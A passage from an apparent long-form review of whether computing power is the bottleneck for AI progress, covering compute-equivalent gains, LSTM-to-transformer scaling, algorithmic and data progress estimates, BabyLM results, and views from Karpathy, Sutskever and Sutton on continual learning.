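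Epoch's explanation is that OpenAI had found a cheaper way to improve its models. Until late 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training, which is everything that comes after it. With the new reasoning methods, tripling the small post-training budget helped at least as much as tripling the large pre-training budget. In Epoch's illustrative example, a model with $2 million of post-training needs $200 million of pre-training if the post-training is ordinary, but only $20 million to reach the same performance with the new methods. Epoch calls this tenfold saving on pre-training a rough figure, and it varies from test to test.

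OpenAI could in principle have used the new methods on a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the problems to train on and the compute for experiments, while competitors, especially Anthropic, were ahead of it in coding. Epoch expected GPT-6 to use more compute again, because companies were increasing post-training compute so quickly that it would soon be a large part of total compute.

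GPT-5 is strong evidence against the idea that a model's ability depends simply on the compute in its final training run. It is weaker evidence against the bottleneck claim, because the final run is a small part of a company's spending on compute. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while training GPT-4.5 cost somewhat less than $500 million. Much of the remainder went into experiments, which seems to fit what Moravec had told Hanson, that ideas come from trial and error and that faster computers speed up the trials. A large model can also write training text for a smaller one, and it isn't clear which model's total should include that compute.

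### A forecast that used compute as its unit

Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report used the compute view to make a forecast that could prove wrong. She estimated how much computing training would require from six biological reference points, then estimated how quickly spending would rise, computing would get cheaper, and better algorithms would reduce the amount required. The forecast date is when a developer can afford the training run, and her median was in the 2050s.

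In February 2026, Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, revisited Cotra's forecast. He judged that compute had been a good unit, since AI had improved fairly predictably and largely through bigger data centres. But the forecast had underestimated the growth of effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. Cotra, and Tom Davidson, who extended her model in 2023, had expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year. Figures from Epoch, partly measured and partly projected, put the growth at 10.7-fold a year. Actual compute grew 3.6-fold, which alone matched the forecast for effective compute, and algorithms became 3 times as efficient.

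Alexander describes the gap AI had to cross as about twelve orders of magnitude. Crossing it takes 22 years at 3.6-fold growth a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold, so counting from 2020, the arrival date moves from 2042 to 2032. The full models are more complicated, but their dates shift similarly. Davidson's moves from 2043 to 2030 when it uses Epoch's figures.

Most of the error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra had estimated at about 30% a year when it was about 200%. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the compute needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months, or progress of about 70% a year. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can't practise on it directly. She also wrote that she had spent the least time on this part of the model.

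These figures give the bottleneck claim only modest support. On a logarithmic scale, actual compute accounts for about 54% of the yearly growth in effective compute, and better algorithms account for 46%. Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how much more compute the old method would have needed to do as well. Any improvement is therefore a multiple of compute by definition, which makes calling compute "a good unit" less of a discovery than it sounds. The unit would fail only if a new method did something the old one could not have done with any realistic amount of compute.

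Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, had objected in 2021 that this was likely. He distrusted the biological reference points and expected a new approach that a steady rate of algorithmic progress couldn't represent. He also thought AGI would probably come sooner than Cotra's median, because so many people were looking for such an approach. Alexander concludes that Yudkowsky was right about the direction but that the new approach has not appeared. He considers reasoning models a noticeable bend in the trend rather than a break with it.

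Critics of Alexander's verdict replied that reasoning models are the kind of change Yudkowsky had in mind, because they altered the relation between training compute and ability that Cotra's forecast depended on. They also argued that a chain of rough guesses can give a useful answer if each guess is within a factor of two or so, but not if the forecaster has no idea what determines one of the quantities, and that averaging six reference points doesn't help if there is no good reason to think any of them is related to the compute AGI needs. Others defended Cotra by arguing that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person, which limits how far it can replace larger training runs.

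Epoch attributes a tenfold saving in compute to reasoning methods, which is one order of magnitude out of twelve, or about a year of progress at the measured rate. If reasoning methods contributed nothing more, Alexander is right to treat them as ordinary algorithmic progress. But a single saving should raise the index once without changing its later growth rate, and the index has been rising faster for about two years. Either developers are still gaining from the rapid expansion of a new kind of training, which Epoch thought in 2025 could not continue at that pace for much more than a year, or reasoning has permanently changed how much ability a given amount of compute produces.

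## How much depends on the choice of architecture and training method?

Epoch AI estimated that reasoning methods gave a tenfold saving in compute, and researchers have made similar estimates for architectures, optimisers and data. These estimates help to show whether almost any flexible network could have served as Moravec's versatile structure, which would make the transformer just the design that people happened to scale up, or whether someone had to find a suitable design first because the same compute would have achieved much less with a worse one.

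### Compute-equivalent gain

The compute-equivalent gain of a new method is the factor by which it cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. If the old method needs 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach some loss and the new one needs 10²⁰, the gain is 3. The gain is the same at every scale only if both methods improve with compute at the same rate, but people usually quote a single number.

Suppose each method's loss follows a power law in compute, as it does under the scaling law above when model size and data grow in the best proportion:

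Old method: L = E + A/Cᵃ

New method: L = E + B/Cᵇ

C is the training compute, E is again the minimum loss, and the other letters are constants fitted to experiments. If the new method uses C₂ and the old one needs C₁ to match it, then A/C₁ᵃ = B/C₂ᵇ. Solving for C₁ and dividing by C₂ gives the gain:

C₁/C₂ = (A/B)^(1/a) × C₂^(b/a − 1)

If the two exponents are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is constant. If b is larger than a, the gain grows with compute, even without further inventions. With a = 0.067 and b = 0.093, for example, b/a − 1 is about 0.39, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4, and a millionfold increase multiplies it by about 200.

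### From LSTMs to transformers

Those two exponents come from an experiment on the most important change of architecture in language modelling, from the LSTM (long short-term memory network) to the transformer. The LSTM, which was the standard language model before 2017, reads a text one token at a time and keeps information about earlier tokens in a memory of fixed size. A transformer can access every earlier token directly.

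A 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues compared hundreds of published language models and estimated that better methods had cut the compute needed for a given performance 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which changes were responsible. They started with a transformer with 3.6 million weights and undid one improvement at a time. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from a better way of keeping numbers inside the network in a manageable range. A newer optimiser gave a 1.67-fold gain, and a newer way of representing word order gave 1.44-fold. No other improvement they undid had given more than 1.2-fold.

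The gains also overlapped. Four of the changes should have multiplied to a gain of 3.55, but undoing all four at once lost only a factor of 1.33. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, which might then run far worse than a Model T did. Testing parts one at a time therefore exaggerates what each contributed. At this small scale, all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, gave a combined gain of 7.9. Published estimates for improvements they didn't test would raise the total to about 76, still far short of 22,000.

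They then trained transformers with about 1.6 million to 29 million weights and LSTMs with about 1.6 million to 20 million. The LSTMs needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. Extrapolating to the compute that developers were using in 2017 gives a gain of about 77 times. The scaling exponents were 0.093 for the transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. A transformer without its main improvements since 2017 had an exponent of 0.089, so these improvements had hardly changed how well the architecture scaled. Changing the optimiser also made little difference to the exponent.

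In the experiments and calculations, the value of one other change, which involved no new architecture, also depended on scale. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most additional compute on larger models. With ten times the compute, a developer following their formula would make the model 5.4 times as large but use only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann's team corrected this in 2022, finding that model size and the amount of text should grow about equally. Gundlach and colleagues calculated how much a developer would lose by following the old advice exactly.

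Their estimate of the total gain since the LSTM, at a 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, has three parts:

| Change | Gain | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Better division between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

The total of 3,360 is nearly twelve doublings, and the two changes that depend on scale account for more than ten of them, or 88%. Most of the last row is an assumed doubling from mixture-of-experts models, which pass each token through only a few of their many parts.

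The 88% share is more reliable than the total of 3,360. In the abstract for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, Gundlach and colleagues gave a total of 6,930 but a share of close to 90%. In the first version, summarised by their laboratory, MIT FutureTech, the share was 91% at the larger budgets of 2025. The total is unstable because a small change in an exponent has a huge effect over a long extrapolation. If the gap between the two exponents were up to a quarter larger or smaller, and the curves still matched the data at 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total could be anywhere from 485 to 35,860.

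The extrapolation is long. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs, and the largest LSTM run used about 10¹⁷ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the 2023 budget. Even the figure of 29 seems to rest partly on extrapolation, because on the fitted curve an LSTM would need almost 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4. The models were also very weak. A loss of 4.4 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 1.2%, compared with about 14% for Chinchilla, though the two models divide text into tokens differently.

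The comparison may also have understated how well LSTMs scale. Gundlach and colleagues gave the LSTM a single layer, because two layers did worse at these sizes, while the transformers gained layers as they grew. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale transformers and very little on scaling LSTMs. But the training texts were only 128 tokens long, which may have hidden some of the transformer's advantage. An earlier study of speech models also found that transformers scale more steeply than LSTMs, so the direction of the result is probably right, but the size of the difference at modern amounts of compute is a guess.

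If the direction is right, compute and architecture don't contribute separately. In the figures used to revise Cotra's forecast, better algorithms account for 46% of the growth in effective compute. Some of that growth would not have happened if training runs had stayed small, because developers would have had the transformer without most of its advantage. Likewise, the extra compute would have achieved much less if developers had kept using LSTMs.

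### Would another architecture have done as well?

The LSTM's weaker performance shows that some flexible architectures are worse than others, but many could still be as good as the transformer. The best evidence for this comes from computer vision, where researchers have spent years carefully developing two very different designs. Convolutional networks have the built-in assumption about position that Brooks pointed to. Vision transformers cut the picture into patches and treat them much like words, so they have to learn more from data. By 2023 many researchers believed that convolutional networks were better with little data but would do worse than vision transformers at large scale.

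In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) at Google DeepMind tested the belief that convolutional networks fall behind vision transformers at large scale. They trained a 2021 family of convolutional networks on about four billion labelled pictures, without changing the design, and then tuned them on ImageNet. The largest used about 110,000 chip-hours and labelled 90.3% of the test pictures correctly. They estimated that vision transformers that scored 90.2% and 90.3% would have taken 120,000 and 130,000 chip-hours on the same hardware. The loss of the convolutional networks also fell as a power law of compute. These results don't show the gap that many people expected, though the comparison isn't perfect, since the vision transformers' results came from other papers and a slightly different collection of pictures.

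Smith and colleagues conclude that compute and data matter most for any "sensibly designed model", meaning one that can represent complicated functions and whose error signal passes through its layers without fading or exploding. Many designs fail the second condition. Very deep networks were extremely hard to train before about 2015, and it took several inventions to make them work.

Researchers have also tried removing nearly all the assumptions about pictures. In a plain multilayer perceptron, every unit in the first layer receives the entire image, so the network would learn equally well if the pixels of every picture were shuffled in the same way. In *Scaling MLPs* (Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann, 2023), such a network trained only on ImageNet labelled 31.7% of its pictures correctly. A small convolutional network reached 69.7%, though it received the pictures at higher resolution.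 After pre-training on 12 million other pictures, a larger perceptron reached 43.3%, or 51.5% with some extra processing of each test picture. On an easier test with ten kinds of object, pre-training helped raise the score from 75.4% to 94.2%.

Bachmann and colleagues take this as further evidence that inductive bias is not crucial at large scale. That seems fair for the easier test, but on ImageNet, the perceptron trained on 12 million extra pictures still did much worse than a small convolutional network trained without them. The perceptron's error fell as a power law, so more compute might close the gap. But nobody has shown this, and Brooks could still be right that learning such assumptions from data would take many orders of magnitude more compute.

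In language, the strongest challenger to the transformer is the xLSTM, a descendant of the LSTM. Attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, takes four times as much computation when a text is twice as long. The xLSTM goes back to a fixed-size memory, so the computation needed to read a text only doubles when its length doubles. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) compared the two in 672 training runs, with models of 80 million to 7 billion weights and compute budgets of up to 8.5 × 10²² FLOP. The xLSTM had the lower loss at every budget.

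The reason seems to be mainly that the xLSTM uses less compute to connect the tokens, so the same compute budget can train a larger model. When Beck and colleagues chose the best model size for each budget, the transformers and xLSTMs fell close to a single line relating loss to size, which means that models of the same size reached about the same loss in either architecture. The xLSTM's advantage should grow with the length of the texts.

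Beck and colleagues developed the xLSTM themselves and compared it with a fairly old type of transformer. Average loss may also understate the value of attention, since the xLSTM's fixed-size memory can't store an arbitrarily long text word for word. State-space models such as Mamba, another alternative to the transformer, have the same limitation. Some developers now combine the two approaches. In Qwen3-Next, which Alibaba released in September 2025, three quarters of the layers use a fixed-size memory and the rest use attention.

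The xLSTM's success also suggests that the old LSTM's problem was its details, not the idea of reading with a fixed memory. But the xLSTM's designers borrowed from the transformer, including the way it alternates between layers that connect tokens and layers that process each token separately. Similarly, in vision, *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) presents a convolutional network that competes with vision transformers after several design changes, most of which other researchers had already tried separately. Because both networks caught up by borrowing from transformers, they are weaker evidence that any flexible architecture would do.

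### Architectures that did not keep up

A broader comparison found much larger differences between architectures. In *Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures*, Tay, Dehghani and colleagues (2022) trained more than 100 language models of ten types, from 15 million to 40 billion weights, on the same text for the same number of steps. The ordinary transformer improved most steeply with compute, with a slope of 0.54, although it was not always the best at a given size. A version with small changes to its internal layers had a slope of 0.49. The slope was 0.25 for the Performer, which replaces attention with an approximation that needs less compute, and only 0.08 for a transformer that reuses the same weights in every layer.

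Models with equal loss could also differ in ability. The largest MLP-Mixer, which replaces attention in part of the network with a fixed mixing pattern, reached the same pre-training loss as the second-largest transformer. After further training on a set of language-understanding tests, the transformer scored 78.3 and the Mixer 58.9. Tay and colleagues suggest that such failures occur because many of these tests require comparing two pieces of text, which attention does easily and some other architectures do not.

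This result is a problem for judging architectures by scaling laws alone, since the two models would have ranked equally under a scaling law for loss. It also means the xLSTM's lower loss doesn't guarantee greater ability.

Tay and colleagues' comparison favoured the transformer, though, because they followed a training recipe that other researchers had developed for it, and some of the alternatives were hard to enlarge in the same way. More tuning might have made some of them competitive. By contrast, Smith and colleagues used a type of network that specialists had already refined for a decade. People spend 100,000 chip-hours only on designs that have done well in smaller tests, so the architectures we see converging at large scale are a selected group.

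It therefore seems that several architectures can match the transformer but that most flexible designs would not. *Implicit bias produces neural scaling laws in learning curves* (2025) supports a similar view, reporting that scaling laws of the same form hold across architectures but that the exponents depend on the details. After a millionfold increase in compute, a small difference in an exponent has a large effect on performance.

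### How fast do methods improve?

Estimates of algorithmic progress are puzzlingly high if changes to the transformer since 2017 have added so little. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, reviewed these estimates in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His study estimated that the compute needed for a given performance falls threefold a year. Later estimates that include some post-training are mostly higher. Ho's best guess is now tenfold a year, and he gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold.

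Ho acknowledges that the evidence is poor. Companies often don't publish their training compute, which leaves few models to compare. One way to estimate progress is to compare the compute used by earlier and later models of similar ability. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, had similar ability and used about a fifth of the compute. Taken literally, this implies that efficiency improves by a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million, a year. The 2024 study also assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time, and a critic calculated that this assumption could have made progress look up to nine times as fast as it was.

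A tenfold annual gain also looks too large when we compare models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3's methods would be nearly a million times as efficient as GPT-2's, yet the two designs are broadly similar. Ho suggests that some of the gain probably came from using the transformer at larger scales, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, and much of the rest from better data. But he doesn't find either explanation fully convincing, and he calls Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation heroic.

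Gundlach and colleagues give an example of how such rates can mislead. Suppose a developer trains mixture-of-experts transformers with more compute every year and never changes the design. The method seems to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but it stays exactly twice as efficient as ordinary transformers, so by that comparison the rate of progress is zero. Both measurements are correct, but a forecaster could use only the second to judge whether anyone is still finding better methods.

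Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposes a more modest account in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He thinks the transformer was very important, and that correcting the balance between model size and data also mattered. He credits all other improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018 with less than a tenfold gain, or about 30% a year. He puts faster code for particular chips in a separate category because, although it can be very valuable, its gains are limited by the fact that no chip can be more than 100% busy.

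Byrnes also suspects that some high estimates count the same progress twice. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity, buys more chips, and finds that the larger system uses only 40%. Its engineers then bring the figure back to 60%, which they may count as a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms. Anyone who multiplies that improvement by the growth in the number of chips counts the same gain twice.

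Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a program that trains a model to match GPT-2's performance for $73, compared with about $43,000 in 2019. He suggests this 600-fold saving might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from faster code and 8 from better data. He chose the factors to fit the total, so the breakdown shows only that his account is consistent with this case. He also says he is not an expert on training language models and wrote the post quickly.

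Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives scale more credit than Gundlach and colleagues do. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, says the assumed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts models may be too low. One later study estimates a sevenfold gain at 10²² FLOP and another a twentyfold gain at 10²⁰, and in both the gain grows with compute. The gain from reasoning methods may also grow with compute, because reinforcement learning rewards a model's successes, and a model too weak to solve any of the practice problems has nothing to learn from. Forethought says there is no conclusive evidence for this.

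### Better data

In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for the improvement left after accounting for compute. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Developers now filter text from the whole web, pay experts to write examples, and use large models to generate training text for smaller ones.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a published model recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models using the different combinations with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. They scored each model on ten fairly easy tests, because losses on different texts are not comparable. By 2025, better data had reduced the compute needed for the same score 12-fold, and better model recipes had reduced it 3.7-fold.

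All the recipes were transformers, so the result fits the finding that the architecture has changed little since 2017. The two gains would multiply to 44, but Patel and Han's figures for the complete change from 2019 to 2025 imply a combined gain of only about 15. This resembles the overlap that Gundlach and colleagues found between individual improvements.

The effects of data selection and model design could both change at larger scale. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from carefully chosen text, while a large one may do better with more text of lower average quality. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped at small budgets and stopped helping at large ones. Patel and Han argue that better model recipes were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible. Many design changes prevent a long run from breaking down, or allow a model to fit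 on thousands of chips. Experiments with small models measure almost none of this benefit.

Some of the gain from data also comes from compute used to train other models. DistilBERT, a 2019 language model that learned from the outputs of a larger one called BERT, kept 97% of BERT's performance with 3% of the training compute. That 3% excludes the compute used to train BERT, without which DistilBERT could not have existed. Filtering and expert writing, however, add human judgement that did not come from compute, so an account of progress that mentions only compute and architecture is incomplete.

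### Does compute buy better methods?

Supporters of the bottleneck claim can accept that methods matter and still argue that compute allows people to find them. Moravec made this argument to Hanson, and it is stronger because the gains from better methods depend on scale. If a new architecture's advantage grows with compute, researchers may not see it until they run a large experiment. Forethought imagines a world with today's computers where nobody has discovered the transformer. In that world, even a badly built transformer might be 100 times as efficient as an LSTM, so someone would almost certainly notice.

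The error in dividing compute between model size and data is a real example. It did little harm in small runs, and Hoffmann's team needed more than 400 training runs to correct it. Automated searches have a related problem, because they have to train every candidate and can rarely do so at full size. Tay and colleagues tested the Evolved Transformer, which came from such a search, on a set of language-understanding tasks. Its two smallest versions scored slightly higher than ordinary transformers of similar size (57.1 against 56.9 and 66.2 against 65.3), but its largest version scored lower (78.3 against 81.5).

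The transformer itself is a partial counterexample. Its inventors at Google trained their best translation model in three and a half days on eight GPUs. Compute had to be cheap enough for the transformer's advantage to show, but many other laboratories had access to similar hardware at the time and didn't think of the design, so the idea seems to have been at least as scarce as the means of testing it.

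AI systems that do research could make ideas less scarce. Some researchers expect them to improve AI faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, because each gain in efficiency would let the same chips run more or better AI researchers. Whether this happens depends on r, the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. If r is greater than 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last, and if r is less than 1, each takes longer. Ho reports that published estimates lie on both sides of 1.

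Ho thinks these estimates need two opposing corrections. If methods have improved tenfold a year instead of threefold, research effort was more productive than people assumed, and r should be higher. But if much of the improvement came from using a few old ideas in larger training runs, research effort contributed less, and r should be lower. He leans toward thinking a compute shortage would prevent explosive acceleration, though he calls the evidence shaky. Forethought is less sure that fixed compute would mean slow progress. If training runs first grew to 10³² FLOP, methods that are useless today might start to work, and AI researchers could then find them quickly.

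Progress in data may depend less on large experiments. Patel and Han report a suggestion by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that automated researchers could try many ways of selecting text and keep whichever trained the best model. But the limited supply of human writing restricts how much selection can help. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that shortages of data would slow an acceleration but probably not stop it. That forecast is about AI systems that can do research by themselves, so it isn't evidence that today's architectures will produce such systems.

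## What might still be missing besides computing power and architecture?

Several people who helped to build today's AI systems doubt that more compute in much the same kind of system will be enough to reach AGI, though they name different missing ingredients. Some point to the enormous amount of text these systems need, others to their lack of goals or of a model of the physical world, and many to their inability to keep learning after training ends.

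### The words a child hears

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Wilcox and colleagues, 2025) reports that children can learn their first language from fewer than 100 million words, while language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. The gap is wider for recent models. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words, more than 100,000 times as many as a child needs.

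The scaling law suggests that a larger model can't make up for missing text. In the corrected Chinchilla formula, one part of the loss depends only on the number of training tokens, and it is 2.2 for 133 million tokens (about 100 million words). With that much text, even an infinitely large model would have a loss of 4.0 and would typically give the right token a probability of less than 2%, compared with 14% for Chinchilla. This estimate applies the formula to far less text than it was fitted to, and it assumes that the model reads everything only once.

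In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford tested how much extra compute can improve models trained on a small amount of text. They trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens, penalised large weights much more heavily than usual, and averaged the predictions of several models. They estimated that with unlimited compute this would match a standard recipe with about five times as much text. Compute can therefore replace some data, but a factor of five is small compared with 100,000.

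In the BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, researchers train the best language model they can on at most 100 million words. Wilcox (2025) concludes from the first round that this is enough for a model to learn robust grammatical generalisations, for example that "the keys to the cabinet" takes "are" and not "is", although the models don't learn them in a plausibly human way.

In the 2025 round of the BabyLM Challenge, each model could read its 100 million words about ten times. The most popular approach was curriculum learning, or ordering the text from easy to hard. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* that changes to the architecture or the training objective worked better. One winner was a mixture-of-experts model and another was a diffusion model, which fills in hidden words across a passage instead of always predicting the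 next one. So with little data, methods matter a good deal, and training compute did not fully predict the results.

Children also see, touch and talk back. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, often points out that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the optic nerves carry two megabytes a second, that makes about 10¹⁴ bytes, slightly more than all the text Llama 3 was trained on. On this view, children learn from less text but not from less data. But blind children learn to talk nearly as early and as well as others, so vision can't explain how children learn language from so much less text.

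BabyLM's results do not support this explanation so far. Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* that none of the 2025 entries that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' baselines. No model that learned through exchanges with a larger "teacher" model beat the entries in the main text-only track. The organisers suspect that the picture track's design was partly to blame for its results, and captioned photographs are in any case a poor substitute for handling objects.

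Charpentier and colleagues found that the small models also didn't reliably develop in-context learning, the ability to pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt. They cite earlier work in which the necessary circuits appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, about 20 to 40 times as much text as the rules allow. A child who has heard far fewer words than that can learn a card game by watching one round.

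These results are hard to interpret because BabyLM models are trained with very little compute as well as little text. The baseline model in the main track has 120 million weights and reads 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats, so its training takes about 10¹⁸ FLOP. By Carlsmith's middle estimate, a twelve-year-old's brain has done more than 300,000 times as much computation. A fairer test would train a model on as many words as a child encounters, with as much compute as a child's brain uses, and no entry has come near that.

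### Is pre-training like evolution or like growing up?

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, thinks that comparing a model with a child leaves out most of the child's training. Like Zador, he points to inborn abilities: a zebra can run after its mother within minutes of birth. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he called pre-training "crappy evolution", the practical way to give a network a starting point for learning. He says that developers are building ghosts, not animals, because the network reaches that starting point by imitating what people have written on the Internet.

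If he is right, training on the 15 trillion tokens corresponds to hundreds of millions of years of natural selection, and a child's learning corresponds to what a model does with a prompt. The data gap would then not be evidence that the method is deficient.

Patel objected that the genome is too small to hold that kind of knowledge, just as it is too small to list the brain's wiring. Storing the 70 billion weights of the larger Llama 3 model at 16 bits each would take nearly 200 times the genome's capacity. He suggested that evolution found an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, whereas pre-training supplies the knowledge itself.

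Karpathy partly agreed. He thinks pre-training both fills the network with facts and builds small internal algorithms for spotting and continuing patterns, which make in-context learning possible. He considers the algorithms more valuable and suspects that the facts hinder models, because models rely on memorized facts. He would like to remove most of the facts and keep what he calls the "cognitive core". This core would be something like a genome, but nobody has yet shown how to extract it.

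Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, offers a way to separate the two explanations. He grants that evolution may have prepared us well for seeing and moving. A teenager can learn to drive in ten hours partly because of excellent eyesight, which Sutskever thinks a five-year-old already has. But our ancestors did no algebra or programming. In *Ilya Sutskever — We're moving from the age of scaling*, in November 2025, he told Patel that people's ability to learn such subjects quickly and reliably suggests they have a better learning method.

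This is a good argument against the idea that evolution gave us the answers in advance. It is weaker against the idea that evolution gave us useful general habits of thought, since algebra draws on older abilities such as language and keeping track of objects. Sutskever also mentions that human neurons may do more computation than people assume, in which case part of the human advantage would come from compute.

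In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Dario Amodei of Anthropic placed pre-training somewhere between evolution and a person's lifetime of learning, and in-context learning between a person's long-term and short-term learning. That seems the most defensible description, but it means we can't expect a comparison with either evolution or lifetime learning to tell us how much data a model should need.

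### Learning from experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that the supply of useful human data is running out and that imitating people could not take AI far beyond human ability anyway. Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Sutton expect future agents to learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions, over years instead of single conversations. The rewards would come from measurements of the world. For instance, a health assistant would learn from a user's sleep and resting heart rate rather than from an expert's opinion of its advice, because an agent that learns only from experts' opinions can't discover a strategy that the experts underrate.

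Their main example is AlphaProof, which writes mathematical proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. It started with about 100,000 human-written proofs, then generated a hundred million more by trial and error, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Mathematics suits this method unusually well because checking a proof is quick and certain, whereas a medical trial can take years and still give an ambiguous answer.

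Silver and Sutton think present technology is a powerful enough foundation if researchers choose the right algorithms. Five months later, Sutton was much harsher about language models. Supporters of scaling often cite "The Bitter Lesson", but he told Patel, in *Richard Sutton*, that these models may be the next example of that lesson because they improve by absorbing human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

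Sutton's deeper objection is that language models have no goals. He uses McCarthy's definition of intelligence, which requires goals, and says that predicting the next token is not a goal because it changes nothing in the world. Without a goal, no answer is right or wrong, so a model can't learn from ordinary use whether its answer was right. Patel replied that developers now use reinforcement learning to train language models to solve mathematical problems, which looks very much like giving them a goal. Sutton accepted this for mathematics but not for the physical world, whose behaviour an agent has to learn by acting in it.

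Patel also asked why learning from experience couldn't start from a language model. Sutton answered with the pattern he described in his essay, that researchers who start from human knowledge become attached to it and lose out, as the version of AlphaGo trained on human games lost to AlphaGo Zero.

Outside games, the record so far favours starting from human knowledge. Karpathy worked on an early OpenAI project, Universe, that tried to train agents to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. The agents started with no knowledge, pressed keys at random, and almost never earned a reward they could learn from. Developers now train such agents successfully on top of language models. DeepSeek's R1 also began as a pre-trained model, and even AlphaProof began with human proofs. Sutton's claim is about the long run, so he may still turn out to be right, but nobody has built a broadly capable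 agent in the way he recommends.

Karpathy criticizes reinforcement learning for giving a long attempt only one score, which he compares to "sucking supervision through a straw". If three of a hundred attempts at a problem reach the right answer, training strengthens every step of those three, including the mistaken ones. A person would review the solution and work out which parts had been useful.

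Sutton and Sutskever both want to use value functions more widely to deal with this. A value function estimates how well a task is going before it is finished. A chess player who loses a piece doesn't need to finish the game to know that something went wrong, and can learn from the mistake at once. Sutskever suspects that emotions do this for people. He describes a patient who lost his emotions through brain damage and still did well on tests, but took hours to choose a pair of socks.

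However, Sutskever says that a system without a value function could do everything that a system with one could, only more slowly. By his account, then, a value function saves compute but does not supply a missing ability. The problem he considers fundamental is that models generalise much worse than people.

### Learning after training ends

A deployed model's weights normally stay fixed, so what it picks up in a conversation remains only in its context, the text it can currently access, and is not carried into the next conversation. Patel calculated that Llama 3's larger model stores about 0.07 bits in its weights per token of training text, but about 320 kilobytes per token in its context, 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago and the context to working memory.

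He thinks people have a process that models lack. During the day we accumulate experiences, and during sleep the brain seems to work some of them into long-term memory. A model might do something similar by reviewing the day's experiences, generating its own practice material and training a small set of extra weights for each user. But training a network on new material often damages what it learned before. Sutton cites this as proof that deep learning generalises badly, and says that when a network does generalise well, it is because researchers kept adjusting it until it did.

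Sutton also argues that no amount of advance training can replace learning on the job, because the world is too big. A developer can teach a model how companies generally work, but not what one client dislikes or how one office really makes its decisions.

Sutskever agrees that continual learning matters, and he thinks the term AGI has misled people about it. People lack most of the knowledge that the term suggests, and they make up for this by learning. He imagines a superintelligent 15-year-old who knows little but could learn to be a doctor or a programmer. This is still close to the usual idea of AGI, because learning a new job is one of the cognitive tasks at which an AGI has to match people.

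He infers that models generalise poorly from the contrast between their test results and their performance in ordinary use. A model that excels at programming contests can introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second. He compares the model to a student who has practised for 10,000 hours and memorised every technique. Another student does well in the same contests after 100 hours, and most people would expect that student to have the better career. Developers may make the problem worse by designing training exercises that resemble the tests they want their models to do well on.

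Karpathy had a similar problem when he wrote nanochat in 2025. He had replaced a standard component for coordinating several chips with his own code, and the coding models kept trying to put the standard one back. Coding models have improved considerably since then, so the example illustrates the problem but is weaker evidence of how serious it is today.

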